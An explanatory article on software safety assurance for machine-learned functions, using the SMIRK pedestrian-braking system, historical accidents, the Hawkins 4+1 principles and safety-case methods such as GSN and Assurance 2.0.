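# Software safety assurance and machine-learned functions: functional insufficiency and residual risk

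## What do safety, residual risk and software safety assurance mean?

Software safety assurance is the practice of building justified confidence, backed by evidence, that software does not contribute unacceptably to the hazards of the system it runs in. Engineers need it wherever a program can hurt someone, for instance in railway signalling, chemical plant emergency shutdown, aircraft flight control or radiation therapy. They claim that the risk is low enough, not that the system will never do harm, and most of the field's basic vocabulary is for defining "risk" and "low enough".

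*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a system that automatically brakes a car for pedestrians. Its developers released both its code and its safety documents. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. A radar detects objects ahead. If the car would hit one within four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector, a neural network (a program that learns its task from example images). If the detector finds a pedestrian, and the image passes two further checks for unfamiliar or physically impossible input, the car brakes at full power.

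### Hazard, harm and risk

Definitions usually start from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for people who draft standards. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. For computer-controlled systems, engineers tend to prefer a narrower definition of a hazard as a state of the system that can lead to an accident under certain conditions. According to the textbook chapter *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, a hazard already contains most of the causes of an accident, and only one or two more are needed for the accident to happen.

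The SMIRK team identified two hazards in their brake. The car might fail to brake for a person on the road (a "missed pedestrian"), or it might brake hard when nobody is there ("ghost braking"). Neither hazard necessarily leads to an accident, because the driver may still brake when the detector misses someone, and ghost braking does no damage on an empty road.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO/IEC break the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For a missed pedestrian, these are how often people step in front of the car, how often the detector fails to see one, and how often the driver or the pedestrian avoids or limits the harm. Borg and colleagues judged the severity of a missed pedestrian to be very high but noted that the driver has a good chance of stopping the car.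 They judged ghost braking to be somewhat less severe, though still possibly fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. Ghost braking is therefore a hazard in its own right, and a developer who makes the detector quicker to brake lowers the risk of hitting a pedestrian but raises the risk of ghost braking.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after risk-reduction measures are in place. IEC (2022) gives an example in its overview of functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. A machine without protection would kill one person about every 10 years. Engineers add a protective function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80, which lengthens the expected interval to about 800 years. The function reduces the frequency of the harm but not its severity. If risk is calculated simply as probability times severity, it falls from 0.1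 expected deaths a year to a residual risk of 0.00125.

The machine is now safe if 0.00125 deaths a year is tolerable, because ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Other standards use "unacceptable" or "unreasonable" risk instead, but none of these definitions requires zero risk. ISO/IEC discourage "safe" and "safety" as labels on products, preferring "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", since buyers are likely to read the word as a promise that no risk exists.

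Commercial flying shows that residual risk can be very small without being zero. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies committee puts the fatality risk of jet airliners in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew once a day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident. The committee also points out that the tolerable level of risk depends on context. A military aircraft may carry more risk than the same aircraft in airline service, and the Wright brothers accepted far more than any passenger would today. Before a system is released, someone has to record the chosen level as an acceptance criterion, and that level can't be chosen on engineering grounds alone.

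### Random failures and systematic faults

The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, divides the causes of failure in electronic control systems into physical faults, such as those from wear, and errors that people made in specifying or designing the system. Physical faults produce random hardware failures. Nobody can say when the image sensor in a particular car will fail, but a manufacturer can run thousands of identical sensors and count the failures to estimate a failure rate. Engineers can then use that rate to calculate how much a second sensor would help.

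A systematic fault is a defect in the specification, design or code. It causes a failure whenever its triggering conditions occur, and only then. All software faults are systematic, because software does not wear out. Duplication, the standard remedy for hardware faults, does little for software, because a second copy of the program contains the same defect and will fail at the same moment.

The limited evidence suggests that systematic faults are also common. IEC cites a study by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, of 34 incidents involving control system failures at chemical plants and on machinery. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of incidents, changes made after commissioning in 20%, and design and implementation in 15%. The sample is too small and narrow to establish exact percentages, but the most common primary cause was a wrong or incomplete specification, which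 correct coding would not have fixed.

A designer can estimate the probability that a sensor will fail. For software, however, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified".

### Integrity levels and the three base standards

The field responded by prescribing how people must work. An integrity level is a grade, based on risk, that sets how rigorously a safety-related function must be developed. IEC has four, called safety integrity levels or SILs. A level 1 function reduces risk by a factor of between 10 and 100, and each further level multiplies that range by ten, up to 100,000 at level 4. The protective function with a factor of 80 is therefore in level 1, although a label in IEC's overview puts it in level 2. In practice, a higher level requires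 more redundancy, more rigorous testing and stricter limits on design and operation.

Each level comes with a target failure measure. The strictest target that IEC permits for a single system in continuous use is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years, which is too long for any test programme to observe. IEC instead lets the developer treat the target as achieved if the system meets all the requirements of the standard, and says that the requirements on systematic faults come from industrial experience and judgement. The target rate is therefore a convention about what careful development achieves. It may well be a good convention, but nobody has measured that rate on the software in question.

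Three standards put this approach into practice, and they recur throughout the literature.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions in any industry. It covers them from first concept to decommissioning, and committees have derived more specific standards from it for process plants, machinery and nuclear power.

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of the standard's second edition, defines four automotive safety integrity levels, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). The standard covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems.

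DO-178C covers software in aircraft. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, published it in 2011, though its first version is older than IEC 61508. Its software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The higher the level, the more objectives the developer must show that the work met.

The concepts of safety, residual risk and software safety assurance developed around software that engineers specify before they write it. Engineers present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of that evidence comes from tracing each piece of code back to a requirement.

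### How a learned function is made

The pedestrian detector has no such code to trace. A learned function gets its behaviour from training on labelled examples, which here are camera images with a box marking the pedestrian. The model is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and SMIRK's has about 7.5 million. A training program runs the images through the model, measures how far its answers are from the labels (the loss), adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. Developers then run the finished model on test data, which are images not used in training, and the share it gets wrong is its error rate. Borg and colleagues also used different simulated people for training and for the final check, which engineers from another company led. They trained the detector on a casually dressed man, a businessman and a woman in business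 casual clothes, and the final check used a child, a businesswoman and a road worker.

A machine-learned pedestrian detector is trained on data, without anyone writing down what a pedestrian looks like. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), contrasts this with the conventional path from requirements through design to implementation. The trained detector depends on the quality and completeness of the data and inherits the data's imperfections.

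Some error is also normal in machine-learned functions. The National Academies note that training rarely brings the loss to zero, and that even zero loss on the training images would guarantee nothing about new ones. SMIRK's requirements allow the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, which looks hopeless beside one failure in a billion hours. The National Academies similarly compare a 5% error rate, considered excellent on a well-known image collection, with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, and conclude that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close the gap.

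The gap is surely large, but the two figures measure different things. One is a share of images, and the other, in IEC's standard, is a number of dangerous failures per hour. SMIRK's camera delivers ten images a second, so missing a person in one image does not necessarily mean hitting them. If misses were independent, a detector that misses a person in 7% of images would miss them in five images in a row less than twice in a million tries. But misses are not independent, because a coat that hides someone from the detector in one image will probably hide them in the next.

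### What can go wrong with the brake

Imagine three cars with this brake, each of which hits a pedestrian.

In one car, a solder joint in the camera has cracked and the image has gone black. This is a random hardware failure. The manufacturer can estimate how often such joints crack, fit a circuit that detects a failed camera and warns the driver, and replace the part.

In another, a programmer has confused units. The radar reports the closing speed in metres per second, but the code treats it as kilometres per hour and converts it, so every computed time to collision is 3.6 times too long. At 70 km/h, the four-second rule should trigger about 78 metres from the pedestrian, but it triggers at about 22 metres. Every car with this software version has the same systematic fault and will brake late every time. Once someone finds the faulty line, they can correct it, and a good review or a test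 against the requirement should have caught it before release.

In the last car, the camera works and the code runs as its programmers intended. A person crosses the road in clothing unlike anything in the training images. SMIRK's detector counts an object as a pedestrian only when its confidence score reaches 0.448. This person scores 0.40, so the car does not brake. There is no broken part to replace or wrong line of code to correct. The detector's 7.5 million parameters produce good answers on most images but a bad one on this image.

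Something close to this has happened on a test track. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested production cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. The cars approached a crossing dummy at 25 mph in the dark or under crosswalk lighting. According to Zino (2025), in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*, a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy in 84% and 88% of the runs, and neither slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective material, which makes people easier for human drivers to see. A Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one run. In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the institute's president concluded that some carmakers need to tweak their systems, which means changing the design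 rather than repairing a fault. A track test like this cannot show whether a learned detector or some other part of the system missed the dummy. IIHS still credits such braking systems with cutting pedestrian crashes by 27% overall.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it was not written for the last car, whose brake did not do its job even though every part worked as built. ISO covers this problem in a separate standard, *Road vehicles* (2022), which acknowledges that a system free of the faults covered by ISO 26262 can still behave dangerously because it fails to perceive its surroundings correctly. The standard raises this concern particularly about machine learning, and calls the underlying shortfall a functional insufficiency. The remaining questions are what exactly went wrong in the car and what evidence could have shown beforehand that it would go wrong rarely enough.

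## What are the established principles of software safety assurance?

The standards for safety-related software differ in their vocabulary and in the techniques they recommend. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (2013), looked for what the standards have in common. The three worked at the University of York, and they arrived at five principles, which they number "4+1":

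- Principle 1: developers define software safety requirements that address what the software could contribute to the system's hazards.
- Principle 2: they preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into more detailed ones.
- Principle 3: they show that the software satisfies the requirements.
- Principle 4: they identify and mitigate any hazardous behaviour of the software, including behaviour that no requirement mentions.
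- Principle 4+1: they establish confidence in all of this in proportion to the software's contribution to the system's risk.

The last principle is numbered 4+1 because it governs how thoroughly developers must carry out the other four. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate each principle with real accidents or systems. Some of their summaries are imprecise, and several of the accidents fit more than one principle.

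### Requirements that name the danger

An infusion pump delivers fluid or medicine to a patient at a rate a nurse types in. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has received reports of "key bounce", a software problem in which the pump registers one keystroke as several. If a nurse types 10 mL an hour and the pump registers the zero twice, the patient gets 100 mL an hour.

Hawkins and colleagues use key bounce to explain principle 1. At this stage engineers treat the software as a black box and work out which outputs would be dangerous, without considering the code inside. One method is a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a hazard such as an overdose and traces the combinations of events that could cause it. Another is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the design and considers what would happen if, for example, a value were too high or came too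 late.

The engineers then write requirements specific enough to test, such as "One press of a key shall enter one digit", which addresses key bounce. "The pump software shall be correct" is too vague to test. Kelly's later slides, *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, give "Control System Fails" as an example of a fault-tree entry that is too vague to be useful.

Hawkins and colleagues, citing FDA documents, report 87 infusion pump recalls between 2005 and 2009 and over 56,000 problem reports, of which about 1% concerned deaths and 34% serious injuries. In 2010 the FDA ordered Baxter Healthcare to recall its Colleague pumps, partly because of software defects. But the 56,000 reports cover pump problems of every kind, and Hawkins and colleagues do not show that any manufacturer had left key bounce out of its requirements. If a manufacturer had included the requirement but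 its programmers implemented it incorrectly, it breached principle 3 rather than principle 1. Key bounce therefore illustrates principle 1 well, but it is weak evidence that neglecting the principle caused the harm.

### Keeping the intent: Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

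The aircraft had three ways to slow down on the ground: wheel brakes; thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards; and spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings and reduce their lift so that the aircraft's weight presses on the wheels. Deploying spoilers or reversers in flight could be catastrophic, so the designers sensibly required that neither deploy until the aircraft was on the ground.

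Software cannot directly detect whether an aircraft is on the ground, so the designers had to define "on the ground" in terms of sensor readings. The spoilers would deploy only if both main landing gear legs carried enough weight, or if the wheels were turning at a speed equivalent to more than 72 knots. The reversers depended on the weight condition alone. The pilots could not override either rule.

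Hawkins and colleagues give the weight condition as 12 tons on each leg. That figure appears to be the total for both legs, because Leyman's *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996) gives 6.3 tonnes as the load needed to compress one leg.

The landing then went as follows:

1. The crew expected a crosswind, so they approached fast and banked the aircraft to the right. The wind had shifted, and they had a tailwind instead, which made them faster still over the ground.
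2. The right main wheels touched down about 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left wheels stayed in the air, so the weight condition was false.
3. The right wheels slid over standing water (aquaplaning) and did not spin up, so the wheel-speed condition was false too. The wheel brakes had a wheel-speed condition of their own and did not work either.
4. Nine seconds later, at about 1,525 metres, the left wheels came down. Both legs now carried enough weight, and the spoilers and reversers deployed. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after that.
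5. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit the embankment 90 metres further on.

The braking came too late, although Hawkins and colleagues write that it "was not activated". The bank to the right was only part of the reason. Leyman, an aeronautical engineer who modelled the landing, estimated that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight, leaving only 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. That is too little to compress both legs, even with the wings level. The spoilers would have shifted the weight onto the wheels, but they could not deploy until the wheels were carrying enough of it. Leyman calculated that a level landing would still have delayed the braking by about four seconds.

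Leyman calculated that a different software rule, which needed only one main leg and the nose wheel on the ground, would have stopped the aircraft on the runway. A lower approach speed or a runway on which the tyres gripped would also have done so, and he concluded that it is not worth trying to isolate a single cause of the accident. The Polish investigators put the cause in the crew's decisions and treated the braking design as something that affected the outcome. Leyman's model relies partly on values he estimated from experience, though its distance for the actual landing is within a few metres of the real one.

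Hawkins and colleagues treat this as a failure of principle 2. The high-level requirement was valid and the software met its detailed requirements, but those detailed requirements did not match the intent in that weather. The Warsaw accident is an early case of what was later called insufficient specification.

It is less clear that the failure belongs under principle 2 alone. The software met the requirement that Hawkins and colleagues call valid, which only prohibits deploying the spoilers and reversers in the air, but it failed to deploy them promptly after touchdown. One could argue that prompt deployment was always part of the intent and that the designers lost it when they translated the requirement into conditions on sensor readings, or that nobody had written a requirement against the hazard of an aircraft on the runway without brakes, which would be a failure of principle 1. Kelly's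 slides use Warsaw under both principle 2 and principle 4, where it is an example of a hazardous side effect of a design decision.

Developers can't write every detail into the top-level requirement at the start because, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, some details depend on design decisions that nobody has made yet. Someone therefore has to check the requirements against the original intent at each level of detail. A record that detailed requirement 14 comes from high-level requirement 3 does not show that anyone made this check.

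### Satisfying the requirements: Mars Polar Lander

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate principle 3 with Mars Polar Lander, an uncrewed NASA spacecraft. It launched in January 1999, which they mistakenly give as the date of its loss. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission for NASA. According to its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), contact ended as planned on 3 December 1999, just before the lander entered the Martian atmosphere, and nobody heard from it again.

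Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, at which point the software was to shut down the descent engines. The legs unfolded while the lander still hung from its parachute, and tests showed that the jolt of unfolding could produce a false touchdown signal. The software accepted a signal as real if it lasted for two consecutive readings, and most of the false signals in the tests lasted that long. The software was supposed to ignore anything the sensors registered before a certain point in the descent, but it kept the false signal in memory. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the software probably began to use the touchdown data at an altitude of 40 metres and immediately shut down the engines, and the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

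This account is a reconstruction, because the lander sent no data during its descent. JPL's review board had "little doubt" about this cause but could not rule out others.

The board rated the test of the touchdown sensing system as inadequate because it did not show how the system would respond to a false signal when the legs unfolded. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000) found that engineers had miswired the sensors in a system test and had not repeated the test after correcting the wiring. This case fits principle 3 well.

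But the requirements were defective too, as Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge in passing. According to Dr. Dobb's, the designers had a requirement to ignore false signals, but it didn't describe the one that occurs when the legs unfold, and they failed to account for it. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for a check that the software was immune to such signals. A tester who followed the written requirements faithfully might have missed the problem, so this was a failure of principle 2 at least as much as of principle 3.

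The hazard analysis, on the other hand, had identified the right danger before the landing. After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to look for ways the landing could fail, and their fault tree included a premature touchdown signal. They then reviewed the contractor Lockheed Martin's description of the software's design and testing and had no concerns. That description was wrong, because the software did not behave as its designers intended, so the experts had accepted poor evidence that the software dealt with the danger.

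### Behaviour that nobody asked for

Principles 2 and 3 concern whether the software does what its developers required. Under principle 4, developers must also find out whether it does anything unsafe that they did not require. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish two sources of such behaviour: design decisions with unforeseen effects and errors made during development.

Their example of a design decision comes from a Boeing 777 flight that left Perth for Kuala Lumpur on 1 August 2005. By their account, one of the aircraft's accelerometers had failed about four years earlier and was giving readings far too high. The software in the unit that processes motion and air data disregarded it, as specified, and used a backup. On this flight the backup failed too, and the software went back to the accelerometer that had failed first, because the designers had built the unit so that a restart cleared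 the record of the fault and made that accelerometer count as available again. The crew got spurious warnings and dangerous autopilot commands. They disconnected the autopilot, overrode the automatic commands by hand, and returned safely to Perth with help from air traffic control.

Clearing fault records at a restart is ordinary behavior for a computer, and it became dangerous only in combination with a second failure years later. A test of the requirement "disregard a failed accelerometer" would have passed unless the tester had restarted the unit partway through. To find the problem beforehand, someone would have had to examine how each feature of the finished design could affect the aircraft.

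Hawkins and colleagues give an example of a development error from the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot air-defence battery did not track or shoot down an incoming Scud. The Scud struck a US Army barracks, killing 28 soldiers and injuring 98. They attribute the failure in part to a loss of precision when the software converted numbers from one format to another, an inaccuracy that grew over time.

Principle 4 requires developers to deal with errors that could lead to hazardous behaviour. They can spend less effort on other errors and don't have to remove every bug. Hawkins and colleagues concede that it may not be realistic to work out whether each possible error could hurt someone. Developers therefore also follow general good practice, such as coding rules that exclude error-prone constructions. The Patriot error shows why this is prudent, since few people would identify a rounding error as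 a threat to life.

### How much confidence is enough?

Developers can never be certain that they have met the four principles. Kelly notes that nobody can prove a set of safety requirements complete, even with unlimited money. Principle 4+1 is a rule for deciding when to stop, and Hawkins and colleagues illustrate it with two systems that had different outcomes.

The primary flight computer of the Boeing 777 is the only means of controlling the aircraft in pitch, roll and yaw, so the crew could lose control if it fails. Its developers therefore had to reach the highest level of assurance. They used triple redundancy, which protects mainly against hardware failures, and produced extensive evidence about the design, including mathematical proofs that it met its requirements.

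The reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has a computerised protection system and a second, hard-wired one. Together they had to meet the highest integrity level. Because the two systems can be expected to fail for different reasons, the engineers could divide the integrity requirement between them, and the software needed less evidence than if the computerised system had been the only protection.

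To illustrate the division with invented figures, suppose that the reactor's protection may fail at most once in every ten million times it is needed. If the hard-wired system fails once in a thousand times, the computer may fail once in ten thousand, since 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, which rules out two computers running the same program.

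According to Hawkins and colleagues, the strength of the evidence depends on what that type of evidence can show and on how far one can trust that the work was done properly. Tests, for instance, cover only some of the possible inputs, and a mathematical proof is only as accurate as the model it is based on. Trust in the work depends on the competence and independence of the people who did it, and on their methods and tools.

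In practice, developers mostly follow the levels in their standard. By Kelly's count, the aviation standard sets 28 objectives at level D and 66 at level A. At level C, tests must execute every statement in the program. Level B also requires tests in which each decision comes out true and tests in which it comes out false. At level A, developers must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Kelly questions whether such a general scheme suits every case. A team that spends effort on a measure that adds no confidence has less left for other work.

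### Where the standards fall short

Hawkins and colleagues compared their principles with the three base standards. The table summarises what they found.

| Principle | DO-178C (aircraft) | IEC 61508 (general) | ISO 26262 (road vehicles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements address hazards | Yes, particularly together with a companion standard, ARP 4754 | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Intent survives decomposition | Tracing of requirements and a specific model of decomposition; weak on intent | Tracing of requirements; weak on intent | Tracing of requirements and a specific model of decomposition; weak on intent |
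| 3. Software satisfies requirements | Core of the standard, traditionally through testing | Core of the standard | Core of the standard |
| 4. Hazardous behaviour found and mitigated | Covers development errors; developers can report safety issues to the system level, but need not look for new ones | Covers development errors; no explicit hazard analysis of the software | Covers development errors; no explicit hazard analysis of the software |
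| 4+1. Confidence matches risk | Grades mainly by severity (in the earlier DO-178B) | Grades by the risk reduction needed | Also considers whether the driver can control the vehicle |

The biggest gap is in principle 4. All three standards treat safety analysis as a task for engineers working on the whole system, who pass requirements down to the software team. The software team then has to show that the software meets those requirements. Nobody is explicitly required to analyse the hazards introduced by design decisions as the software develops, such as a decision that a restart clears the fault records. Kelly credits DO-178C in his slides with recognising that design work can introduce new failure modes, and that developers should pass the resulting extra requirements to the system safety assessors. He still concludes that standards address principle 4 less well than the first three.

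### Are the principles "immutable"?

Hawkins and colleagues call their principles the "immutable core of any software safety justification", constant across industries and projects. They say they observed these principles in standards and best practice. That fairly describes principles 1 to 3 but fits principle 4 less well, since by their own account the standards contain only part of it. They are recommending that the standards include the rest, and the 777 incident is a good argument for doing so.

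The principles would hold everywhere because they are more or less true by definition. If the requirements cover every way in which the software could contribute to a hazard, their intent is preserved, the software satisfies them, and it does nothing else hazardous, then the software doesn't contribute to hazards. No accident could refute this, because an investigator could describe whatever went wrong as a failure of at least one of the four principles. The Warsaw and Mars Polar Lander accidents could each be described as failures of two or three. The principles are useful as a list of what developers must achieve, but the fact that they always hold is little evidence that any particular way of achieving it works.

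Accident data could answer that second question, but Hawkins and colleagues don't provide the kind needed. They chose their accidents afterwards to illustrate the principles, and they use the 777 flight computer and Sizewell B to show how engineers made a decision, without reporting how the systems performed. A real test would compare the number of dangerous failures in projects that followed a given practice with the number in similar projects that did not. Kelly acknowledges the problem for principle 4+1 in particular, saying that no significant body of evidence connects the grades in the standards with the risk reduction that projects actually achieve.

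Kelly repeats all five principles almost word for word in his slides, but warns developers not to treat compliance with a standard as a "talisman of confidence". A team can, for example, hold the requirements review that a standard requires and still miss the hazard. He wants developers to show how they met each principle for their particular system, and to record the judgements they relied on so that others can challenge them.

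## How does a safety argument support certification, and how well does it work?

A developer needs a safety argument to show that a system meets the five principles. This argument is a chain of claims and reasoning that leads from the evidence to the conclusion that the system is acceptably safe. The argument and its evidence make up the safety case, which some regulators judge before they let a system into service. Other regulators mainly check that the developer carried out the activities a standard prescribes.

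### Following a list or making a case

DO-178C's objectives for aircraft software are a typical list of prescribed activities. According to Rushby (2017), 33 of the objectives at level A require independence, meaning someone other than the person who did the work must check it. An assessor can go through such a list item by item, and two assessors will mostly agree on whether an item is present.

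Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that an auditor can check every document a standard requires while the argument connecting those documents to safety stays implicit. That argument depends on assumptions about the systems in use when the standard was written, for example that safety functions are fairly simple. This assumption holds for a light barrier that shuts down a machine when someone breaks the beam, but not for a mobile robot that predicts where people will walk and steers around them. The robot's developer could produce every required document without learning whether the requirements were adequate for it.

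In certification by argument, the developer must justify, with evidence, the claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and the assessor looks for weaknesses in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that assessors do not rebuild the argument themselves but may commission independent analyses, whose results can force a revision.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. According to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), Britain then used them more widely because a 1970s committee on safety at work found that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and that many rules were out of date before or soon after they took effect.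 Offshore oil and gas, the railways and the armed forces later adopted safety cases, and UN rules now require them for automated driving.

The two approaches overlap, because a developer can cite compliance with a standard as evidence in a safety case. But an assessor needs more judgement to evaluate an argument than to check compliance. Britain's Ministry of Defence asks for a case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid" without defining any of these words in its standard, as Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues note in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011).

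### An argument for the brake

When a safety argument is written in ordinary prose, readers have to work out which sentences are claims and how those claims support each other. Many engineers therefore draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The Safety-Critical Systems Club publishes the rules for these diagrams in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018). Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of Britain's military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

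The notation has five main elements:

- A goal is a claim that the developer wants the reader to accept.
- A strategy explains how the developer divides a goal into smaller ones.
- Context is information that the reader needs to interpret the argument, such as a list of hazards.
- An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without proving it.
- A solution is a reference to evidence, such as a test report.

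Suppose a carmaker wanted to sell a car with a brake like SMIRK's. A small argument for it might look like this:

- Goal 1: The brake is acceptably safe on the roads for which the carmaker approves it.
  - Context: a description of those roads, and a definition of "acceptably safe".
  - Strategy: deal with each hazard in turn.
  - Context: the hazard list, which contains missed pedestrians and ghost braking.
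  - Assumption: the list is complete.
  - Goal 2: The risk from missed pedestrians is acceptably low.
    - Strategy: follow the signal from the radar to the brakes.
    - Goal 3: The software calls the pedestrian detector whenever the car would hit an object within four seconds. Solution: a code review and tests of the time calculation.
    - Goal 4: The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Solution: results on test images.
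    - Goal 5: The brakes apply full power on command. Solution: measurements on a test track.
  - Goal 6: The risk from ghost braking is acceptably low.
    - Goal 7: The car hardly ever brakes when the road is empty. Solution: records of test drives without pedestrians.

An assessor could start by checking the argument against the three accidents imagined earlier. The programmer who confused metres per second with kilometres per hour violated goal 3, and the review or the tests should reveal the error. The cracked solder joint in the camera doesn't appear anywhere in the argument, so the carmaker has to add a goal about hardware failures. The pedestrian whom the detector scored too low is a harder case, because the detector can miss 7% of pedestrians and still satisfy goal 4. This accident could therefore happen even if goals 3, 4 and 5 were all true, so the assessor should ask whether those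 goals are enough to establish goal 2. Drawing an argument as a diagram makes its structure clear but doesn't make it a good argument, as Hawkins and colleagues say.

### Reasons to believe each step

Hawkins and colleagues, including two of the three people who wrote the five principles, complained that developers mixed claims about the system with reasons for trusting those claims. Developers added anything that might bear on safety, "just in case". The arguments grew so long that necessary steps got lost and reviewers overlooked weak ones.

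They proposed writing two arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls its hazards. A separate confidence argument explains why anyone should believe the safety argument. The developer connects the two at assurance claim points, which are marks on the connecting lines of the GSN diagram. There are three kinds:

- A point on context, such as the hazard list, calls for reasons to think that the list suits this car and these roads, and that the people who compiled it worked carefully.
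- A point on evidence, such as the test results under goal 4, calls for reasons to think that the tests suit the claim and that the testers ran them properly. They might have tested the wrong version of the software, for instance.
- A point on an inference, such as the step from goals 3, 4 and 5 to goal 2, calls for reasons to think that the lower goals are sufficient.

For each assertion in a safety argument, the developer gives grounds for it, identifies what is still unknown, and explains why the unknowns are tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "assurance deficit" for a gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence. Filling the gap might produce evidence of danger, but the gap itself isn't such evidence. If nobody has analysed a program for infinite loops, for example, the developer should ask how likely it is that an analysis would find one.

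If the brake's test images show nobody in a wheelchair, the carmaker could treat this deficit in any of the four ways that Hawkins and colleagues describe. It could change the design by adding a sensor that detects people another way, restrict the brake to roads without pedestrians (which would defeat its purpose), add an independent line of evidence to the safety argument, or extend the existing tests with images of wheelchair users. The last option is probably the cheapest, and it might reveal that the detector needs more training.

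No developer can remove every deficit, so someone has to decide which ones to tolerate. Hawkins and colleagues want the effort spent on a deficit to reflect its risk, which experts judge by estimating how likely the assertion is to be false and how badly that would damage the main argument. In their hypothetical insulin pump example, one deficit is that a word processor might have corrupted the design document. They tolerate it because nobody has reported such corruption, and because tests of the pump itself would expose a corrupted document. The second reason is much stronger, because a lack of reports means little unless somebody was looking for the problem and would have reported it.

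Several lines of evidence can also share the same deficit. If the carmaker produced both the test images and the test drives with one simulator, an unrealistic simulator would undermine both goal 4 and goal 7. Writing a confidence argument for every assertion may be impractical for a large system, in which case Hawkins and colleagues would start with the assertions that matter most for reducing risk.

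Some claims depend on what people do after the sale, such as whether garages realign the camera when they replace a windscreen. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* extends the method to these claims by linking a separate argument about operation to the design argument at marked points.

Hawkins and colleagues report from "preliminary experience" that the separation made arguments clearer and the core safety argument smaller. This helps readers, but it does not show that reviewers found more flaws.

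### Looking for what could defeat the argument

According to Hawkins and colleagues, most steps in a safety argument are inductive, meaning that the lower claims make the higher one probable without proving it. Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and Rushby do not accept such steps. Their method for building and assessing these arguments, Assurance 2.0, requires the lower claims to logically entail the higher one. If the lower claims only "strongly suggest" it, Bloomfield and Rushby say, the step is fallacious or a claim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw.

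The developer fills such gaps with side-claims, which state the conditions under which a step is valid. For example, the step from "missed pedestrians and ghost braking each pose a low risk" to "the brake is safe" is valid only if there are no other hazards and these two cannot combine into a worse one. The developer must support this side-claim, perhaps with the record of a diligent hazard analysis. The uncertainty remains, but the developer has stated it as a claim that an assessor can challenge.

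Assurance 2.0 also requires two steps to get from evidence to a useful claim. The first step establishes a claim about what was measured, such as "The detector missed 5% of the pedestrians in our test images." The second step goes from that to the claim the carmaker needs, such as "The detector will miss at most 7% of pedestrians on the road." For the second step, the carmaker has to explain why the test images represent the road well enough. This explanation is easy to forget when the safety argument puts a test report directly under a goal.

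Developers and assessors also look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or a step might fail. One defeater for the brake might be that the detector misses people in reflective clothing, which the IIHS track tests make a credible worry. The carmaker could try to refute it by testing the detector on such clothing. If the detector failed, the carmaker would have to change it or narrow the claim. The carmaker could also keep the defeater as a residual doubt, but only after showing that the doubt poses negligible risk.

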